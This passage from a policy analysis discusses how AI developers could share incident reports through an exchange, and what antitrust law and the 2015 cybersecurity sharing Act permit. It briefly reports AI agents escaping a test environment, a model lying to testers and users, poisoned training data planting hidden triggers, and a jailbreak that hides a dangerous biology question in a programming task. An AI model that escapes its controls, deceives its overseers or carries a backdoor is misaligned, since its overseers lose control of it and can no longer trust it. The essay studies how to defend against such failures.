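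Test results are harder to classify. One example is how often Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action when Anthropic simulated one of its incidents. If a court could use that figure against the company, a more cautious developer might not run the simulation. If the figure were protected, customers might keep using the model unaware of the risk. Measured results should probably count as facts once a model is in use outside the company, because other people are then at risk. The engineers' speculation about the cause could stay protected.

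Companies would also be tempted to protect every awkward fact by putting it in a document called "analysis". The rule would therefore have to exclude any record that existed before the company wrote its report, or that the company would have kept anyway. An outsider would sometimes need to check. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes working with developers to analyse their internal incidents and share the evidence with the public. An evaluator in that position could at least tell the public whether a company's account matched its logs.

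In October the US president's Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must immediately give notice of incidents and fix them, Curi reported. It is unclear whom they must notify. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply, since the group's role is to advise the president. If companies notified only the government, victims could still find out late.

### The exchange as a target

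If members reported candidly to an exchange, it would hold a record of their worst failures. A state-backed attacker could learn more from that record than from any single developer, including which jailbreaks worked on several companies' models and which of those nobody had fixed.

If all six members download every report, a thief could steal the reports from the exchange or any member, and would need to breach only the least secure of the seven organisations. Letting members read sensitive reports only on the exchange's own system would leave one place to defend, but engineers could not run the material against their own models. The exchange could apply this restriction only to reports on dangerous capabilities and let members download ordinary jailbreaks.

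Security could also depend on how dangerous the information is. Pistillo and Stix propose that government AI safety institutes protect reports more strictly as a model's abilities approach an agreed danger threshold, and classify them if necessary. A private exchange could tighten protection gradually in the same way. Classification would be a last resort, since it would shut out engineers without clearances.

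The exchange should keep senders' names in a separate system, so that a thief who took the reports would not automatically learn who wrote them. With only six members, an expert could probably still work out who sent most reports, but a blackmailer would have no written proof. Once its analysts had finished asking questions, the exchange could delete the names, as NASA does with pilots' reports, but it could not then go back to the sender if a similar incident happened a year later. It could also delete the prompts that make up a jailbreak once every member had confirmed a fix, and keep only the general lesson. It would have to set a timetable for these deletions in advance, because destroying records after an investigation begins could be an offence.

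To trace leaks, the exchange could give each member a copy with slightly different wording. If a passage appeared in public, the wording would show whose copy it came from, but not whether an employee had leaked it or a thief had stolen it. The exchange should also promise that if someone breaks in, it will tell members within a fixed number of hours and list the reports the intruder could have read, so that members can first repair any faults in those reports that they haven't yet fixed.

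## Competition law, liability and the legal shelter for sharing

A report can get its sender into legal trouble even if it never leaks. The companies that receive it are the sender's competitors, and some exchanges between competitors can violate competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. A report could also lead to a lawsuit if it contains a customer's private messages or wrongly blames a company for an attack.

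### When talking to a rival breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies rarely write such agreements down, so courts look at what they told each other. Suppose two AI developers are racing to release a new model, and one tells the other that its model won't be ready before March. The second no longer has to hurry and can keep selling its old model. Neither has promised anything, but customers have lost some of the benefit of competition, and a court might infer an agreement from what the two companies do next.

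Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or divide up customers without asking whether they did any good, but they judge most exchanges of information by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an American engineering society's ban on its members competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that this was an argument to make to Congress. Courts could also reject a safety argument from developers who agreed to release their models more slowly.

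Sharing information through an intermediary doesn't remove the antitrust risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent US appeals over software that recommends prices to competing firms. Both decisions depended on whether the software pooled the competitors' non-public information. British authorities are investigating hotel chains that may have shared information through a common data supplier. An ISAC also pools non-public information from competitors, so its antitrust risk depends on the kind of information it handles.

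In a 2014 joint policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement deals with technical material, such as attack signatures and the measures that stop attacks. It does not cover prices, costs, output, customers or strategic plans, and it doesn't settle whether AI developers may coordinate the pace of their work or the timing of releases. A warning that an unreleased model can help design a virus is hard to classify, because it contains technical information about a threat but also reveals the sender's progress to competitors.

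The EU's rules reach further. Mayer Brown notes that the European Commission can bring a case over an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. EU courts presume that a company receiving a competitor's plans will take them into account. The 2015 Act has no force in Europe, so developers that compete there would have to keep commercial plans out of their reports whatever US law allowed.

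An exchange can also break the law by keeping a company out. If developers needed membership to compete, a qualified developer that the members rejected could sue them for an illegal boycott. Sharing the name of a suspicious customer carries a similar risk. Each member may decide for itself to close the customer's account, but an agreement among members to refuse service is much harder to defend.

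### What the 2015 Act protects

A policy statement can't stop a customer or a competitor from suing. The 2015 Act gives companies firmer protection, but only for information that meets its definitions.

The Act defines a cyber threat indicator as information necessary to describe or identify certain features of an attack. These include an intruder's scouting of a system, a security weakness, a method of exploiting it or of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused or could cause. The Act also covers "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks a malicious address. Both definitions rely on the term "cybersecurity threat", which means an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data on it. An action that only breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement does not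 count, which may be one reason developers were unsure how much they could share about distillation.

Companies may share indicators with each other, with an ISAC or with the government. If they do so for a cybersecurity purpose and follow the Act's rules, it protects them in several ways:

- *Antitrust.* Private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other to prevent or investigate an attack.
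- *Lawsuits.* Courts must dismiss claims against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator. To get this protection when it shares with the federal government, a company must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's system.
- *Public records.* Indicators that a company gives to federal, state or local government are exempt from freedom of information laws. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) adds that sharing them does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.

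The Act also overrides conflicting state laws. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, considers this critical to companies' confidence. CNA reported that the Act also protects companies that monitor their own networks for attacks, since such monitoring might otherwise violate wiretapping rules.

In return, a company must check each indicator before sharing it and remove any information that it knows identifies a particular person and that is not directly related to the threat. The bank with the fake payroll page could share the thief's email address but would have to delete the name of the employee who clicked. An AI developer has more to remove, because the record of a jailbreak may include a long conversation in which the prompt that defeated the filter is mixed with irrelevant material, such as the same user's questions about a divorce.

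### Five exchanges under the Act

The Act protects particular information, not everything members of an exchange say to each other, so one email could contain a protected paragraph and an unprotected one.

| What a developer shares | Position under the 2015 Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's address | Clearly covered | It identifies the source of an attack on a computer system |
| A poisoned dataset | Doubtful | The planted text may reveal an attack, but the rest of the data isn't necessary to describe it |
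| A safeguard bypass | Doubtful | The safeguard may exist to prevent harmful answers, not to protect a computer system |
| An account of a model's unauthorised behaviour | Doubtful | Traces of a break-in qualify, but an explanation of how the developer trained the model may not |
| A plan to delay a release | Outside | It is a business decision, and the Act does not permit exchanges about future competitive planning |

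The Act defines a threat in terms of actions and doesn't require that a person took them. When Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces of its July breach, it could have shared that name under the Act, even though the intruders were AI agents.

Poisoned training data is harder to share under this legal shelter. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A developer could share those documents as a description of an attack on its model's integrity. But the attacker may only have posted text on a public website that the developer chose to collect from, and a court would have to decide whether this was an "unauthorised effort" against the developer's systems. Poisoning also leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. A developer that could not tell which documents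 were malicious might have to share a large part of its dataset, which would show competitors how it selects training data and could reveal many people's personal information.

The Act covers a "method of defeating a security control", and defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. That probably includes only some safeguard bypasses. A prompt that makes an agent hand over another customer's files defeats such a control. A jailbreak that scatters a dangerous biology question through a programming task probably does not, because the computer works normally and nobody's data leaks. A developer could argue that any evasion of its filters is unauthorised use of its system. No court seems to have tested that argument, although jailbreaks are among the main things that Frontier Model Forum members share.

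An account of the escape of OpenAI's agents in late May would have been partly covered. The weakness that let the agents out of their test environment fits the definition, as do the traces they left. An engineer's theory about which training rewards had encouraged them to look for a way out fits it much less well, and a report that a model lied to its testers but entered no system without authorization may not describe a cybersecurity threat. Protection is therefore weakest for the information other developers most need to fix their own models.

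An exchange outside the Act is subject to ordinary antitrust law but may still be legal. A factual warning about a jailbreak would probably be lawful because it contains no prices or plans. But the sender can't be certain of that in advance and loses the Act's protection against other kinds of lawsuit. A joint plan to delay a release carries much more legal risk, because antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers.

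### The Act's repeated expiry

Congress limited the 2015 Act to ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025, just before a federal government shutdown. In November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, which ran to 30 September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that this extension left the Act's definitions and conditions unchanged.

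A stopgap spending law then extended the Act to 11 December 2026. As of 5 December, there was apparently no further extension. The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act until 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

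Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says that the Act's six-week lapse in 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing. Business groups still say another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Established ISACs could rely on confidentiality contracts, years of habit and the 2014 statement, which does not expire. During a lapse, a new exchange for AI would have only the statement and whatever contract its members had signed. Lawyers' advice published on Mondaq is that companies unsure of the Act's cover should seek protection in contract terms. A contract can stop members from suing each other, but it does not bind customers who never signed it.

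A long renewal would not settle the doubtful cases either. According to MeriTalk, the House provision would define AI and address AI that companies use for cybersecurity. That would help a bank that uses AI tools to detect intruders more than a developer whose own model has broken into a system.

Companies also need a lawful setting for meetings with officials. US law generally requires groups that advise the government to open their meetings and papers to the public, which is unworkable when they discuss unrepaired flaws. From 2006, infrastructure companies met officials in a forum exempt from this requirement, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, until the Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025. CISA's ANCHOR-CI councils replaced it 16 months later. Neither body could give companies antitrust immunity, because a department cannot waive a statute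 by convening a forum.

### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that the leading companies coordinate on common safety standards, and recognised that this might conflict with antitrust law. He wrote that the government would not have to join their discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

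Amodei's argument rests on competitive pressure. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, so each may want a slowdown but be unwilling to go first. Sharing more warnings would not solve this problem, because the companies would have to know that their rivals were slowing down too, and antitrust lawyers warn against that kind of understanding.

OpenAI supported cooperation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that it could begin the work without waiting for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and cited airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*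 (2026). The comparison works for reports of near misses but would not work for an agreement between airlines to cancel flights.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was hostile to the request. He said, as his personal opinion, that when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". Regulations can keep new companies out of a market, and an exemption would let existing ones stop competing with each other. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

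Other current and former officials thought existing law was adequate. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who led the division this autumn, cited the 2014 statement and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

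Kanter and OpenAI are probably right about warnings, tests and most technical standards. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were already negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercially available models, in which each would promise not to keep the other's data. They can do this without discussing release dates. Amodei has the better argument about a joint slowdown, which neither the 2014 statement nor the 2015 Act covers. But Ferguson's suspicion is also most reasonable there, since a slowdown could protect the leaders' profits as well as the public. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a joint slowdown.

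### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all U.S. subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow development, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less than they would be under full competition.

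The plaintiffs date most of the agreement to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described the pressure not to slow down alone. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

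The public evidence looks thin for a claim of this size. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies committed to something, and endorsing an essay is not the same as agreeing to delay a model. The July statement was a request for government action, and US law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been holding private talks about safety before the plaintiffs sued, and if the lawsuit survived the early stages, they could be forced to hand over messages from those talks.

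No court seems to have ruled on the case by early December. On 8 November, the Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) listed it among the quarter's new lawsuits. Even a weak case may affect an exchange, because a company's lawyers could limit what its engineers tell competitors until the case is over.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was good at lying to users. OpenAI made that decision about its own product, so the plaintiffs' argument would not apply. If OpenAI had first asked Google to hold back a competing model, the same decision could have been evidence against both companies.

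### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to adopt controls and audits, and to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also agreed that the controls should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, so the meetings could easily cover incidents like those of the summer.

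President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). His signature would make it politically awkward for his officials to attack the meetings, but it cannot create an exemption from antitrust law, so subscribers, competitors and state attorneys general could still sue.

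The accord's wording helps the companies somewhat. It makes each company responsible for developing "its own technology" safely, which is closer to the plaintiffs' idea of individual accountability than to Amodei's coordinated slowdown. Reuters reported that at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies set a shared target for each board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. A shared deadline for checking safety controls leaves every company free to release what it likes, so it is legally less risky than a shared minimum testing time before release, which could slow all six at once.

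### Ways to make sharing safer

Updated guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would probably be the quickest improvement, and the department is reportedly considering it. The agencies could confirm that the reasoning in their 2014 policy statement also covers jailbreaks, poisoned data and accounts of escaped agents, and give examples of details to leave out. Guidance would reassure most engineers' lawyers, but it would not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw it.

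In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan they have described. In 2000 the department gave a favourable letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum could ask for a similar letter for its own agreement. It would have to describe the arrangement in more detail than it has published, and the department normally makes its letters public, so outsiders would also learn more about the rules. But a letter covers only the facts in the request, so the Forum would need an updated one if the exchange began to handle a new kind of report.

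Only a statute could give lasting protection against private lawsuits. In June, Latta (2026), a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed a detailed version in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The amendment would let companies share information in good faith about listed AI security risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons, manipulated training data that could lead to serious harm, and behaviour that substantially reduces people's ability to control a model. It would therefore cover the dangerous biology jailbreak and many accounts of escaped agents. Coverage of both is doubtful under the 2015 Act.

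Latta's text would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model, provided they first told the attorney general and the FTC in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. The notices would be exempt from public records laws. Protecting these agreements is a much bigger step than protecting warnings, and Latta's text has fewer limits than the 2015 Act. Its ban on price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price information applies only to information sharing, not to agreed delays. It also omits the 2015 Act's bans on exchanging customer lists and future competitive plans.

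The protection would still have gaps. A company would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security, so subscribers could put it through an expensive lawsuit. Companies would also lose the exemption if the attorney general or the FTC decided that they were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. That check is sensible in principle, but it would make a developer's protection depend partly on its relations with the administration.

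In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a related bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) says the bill would cover model theft, attacks on AI systems, weapons risks and loss of control, but does not mention agreed delays. Google and Health-ISAC support the bill. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI argued that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Even if Kanter is right that safety work is already legal, this may be the best reason to pass such a law, because it would help show whether a company was silent for fear of a lawsuit or of embarrassment.

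The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026), and the House version has co-sponsors from both parties (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Gold (2026) reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, which may also renew the 2015 Act (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Banks and Schiff proposal had gone into that bill. Neither had become law by early December, as far as public reports show.

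An independent body can reduce the risk under existing law. Its staff could remove prices, customer names and release dates from each report before sending on the technical warning. A lawyer could attend meetings, keep members to a written agenda and stop any discussion of their plans. The Forum says its exchange complies with competition law, but has not published procedures of this kind. Such procedures would slow sharing, so engineers should be able to send an attacker's address, which the 2015 Act clearly covers, without waiting for a lawyer.

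Such a body could also help with dangerous models without arranging a joint delay. Suppose it tested two developers' unreleased models and found that both gave useful help with a biological weapon. It could tell each developer privately about its own result and let each decide what to do. Both might then delay without any agreement between them. But each would know that its competitor might release first, so the pressure that led Amodei to ask for a waiver would remain. The companies could instead jointly ask Congress for a rule that applied to all of them.
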